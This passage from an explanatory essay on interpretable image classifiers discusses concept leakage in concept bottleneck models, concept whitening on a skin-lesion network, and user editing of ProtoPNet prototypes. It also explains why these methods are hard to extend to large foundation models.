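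High accuracy on the concepts therefore doesn't show that the units mean what their names say, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also points out. The paper's test ranks the concepts from weakest to strongest by how well their true values correlate with the category. It then trains one classifier on the true values and another on the model's predictions, adding concepts step by step in that order. If the predictions do better than the true values, they must contain information about the category that the true values lack.

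*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, using one training run for each. In the table, leakage about the category is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the category than the true concept does. Leakage between concepts is how much more information two predicted concepts carry about each other than the true concepts do.

| Design | Leakage about the category | Leakage between concepts |
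|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model looks best, but according to the paper it predicts the category from the picture rather than from its concepts. Its concept units leak little because the model doesn't need them for the answer, so a low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts.

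One proposed fix is to round every concept prediction to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the example, both species would then have the value 1, and accuracy would fall back to 50% until somebody added a concept that distinguishes them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an ad hoc version of a more general idea, the information bottleneck, which aims for a representation that keeps all the information about a chosen variable and nothing else. It also criticises concept embedding models, which use richer representations of concepts to improve accuracy but tend to leak more information as a result. The difference between the first two rows of the table fits that criticism, although one run is weak evidence.

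Leakage means that the named units do not let people read the model's reasoning as promised. However, researchers could measure leakage because the designers had said beforehand what each unit should mean.

### The "irregular border" axis

The network with concept whitening that has attracted most attention judges whether skin lesions are malignant. Chen, Bei and Rudin trained it on pictures from a collection of 9,058 and supplied two concepts, "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm". Its accuracy, weighting malignant and benign lesions equally, was 72.3%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18. To find out how much the network relied on each of the 512 axes in a late layer, they calculated

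importance = error after shuffling the axis's activations among the pictures ÷ original error

An importance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference. The age axis scored about 1, and the size axis scored higher than roughly three quarters of the axes. Axis 76, which had no assigned concept, was the most important.

Duke Today reported that the network appeared to have formed a concept of "irregular border" on its own, and quoted Rudin as saying that the method had revealed a shortcoming in the dataset. The paper's claim is more cautious. The researchers covered small patches of the ten pictures that activated axis 76 most strongly to see where the activation dropped. They write that this axis, compared with six others, "seems to more consistently focus on the borders of the lesions". They note that doctors regard an irregular border as an important sign of melanoma, and suggest creating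 an axis for it in future work.

So the researchers interpreted the axis after training, although the network was designed to make that unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues had labelled ordinary units in much the same way. The evidence for "border" comes only from the axis's highest activations. The evidence for "irregular" is weaker still, because the researchers didn't compare lesions that have ragged borders with lesions that have smooth ones. The axis might respond to any sharp change from dark to light skin.

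However, concept whitening offers a way to test the label. Doctors could mark which lesions have irregular borders, and the researchers could train a new axis on pictures of those lesions. If the label is right, the new axis should take over much of the importance of axis 76. Chen, Bei and Rudin explain that the dataset has no such marks, so they could not measure how much irregular borders matter to the network.

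Even an axis with an assigned name may need interpretation. In the second layer of a scene classifier, the pictures that most activated the "airplane" axis tended to show white or grey objects on a blue background. The "bed" axis seemed to respond to warm colours, but when the researchers summarised each grid of activations by its maximum, it seemed to respond to boundaries between colours. The researchers describe these as simpler characteristics that the network had learned. Another possible reading is that a layer this early can't represent beds, so the name describes the training pictures better than it describes the unit.

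### Recent networks and larger models

By 2025, Rudin's group was using the variety of good models to let people repair ProtoPNets. Donnelly and colleagues keep a trained network's convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and search for all the last-layer weights that perform nearly as well. The search covers only part of the full Rashomon set, but it takes less than 20 minutes, and a user can then remove a prototype in seconds.

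In one test, the researchers added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that people without training can find and correct a visible fault, though a coloured square is much easier to notice than a trace of JPEG compression.

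The other test used a ProtoPNet that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. The researchers judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either duplicated others or focused on something outside the lesion. They removed nine, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Both figures are for ProtoPNets, so they don't show how an unconstrained network would have performed. The software warned that the tenth prototype was essential, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Perhaps the network relied on something medically irrelevant, or perhaps the researchers had misread the patch. The prototype's weight is known exactly, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

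The networks in these experiments are convolutional classifiers designed in 2017 or earlier. One way to extend the approach to larger models is to leave the model unchanged and build an interpretable classifier on top of it. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) does this with a foundation model (a large model trained for many uses) that processes images of the digestive tract. The classifier stores several prototypes for each category because one would represent a varied category poorly. The paper also mentions a method that breaks a trained classifier's last layer into prototypes without changing its accuracy.

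These methods make it easier to see how a decision follows from comparisons, but the comparisons use numbers computed by the large model. Unlike in ProtoPNet, training can't rearrange the activations around the prototypes, because the large model doesn't change. The problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found therefore remains, and anyone who wants to know why two images count as similar has to interpret the large model's units after training.

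The classifier also needs a fixed list of categories, just as a concept bottleneck needs a fixed list of concepts. Doctors might agree on such a list for skin lesions. Writing one for a general-purpose language model seems much harder, because the model has to answer questions its designers never anticipated.
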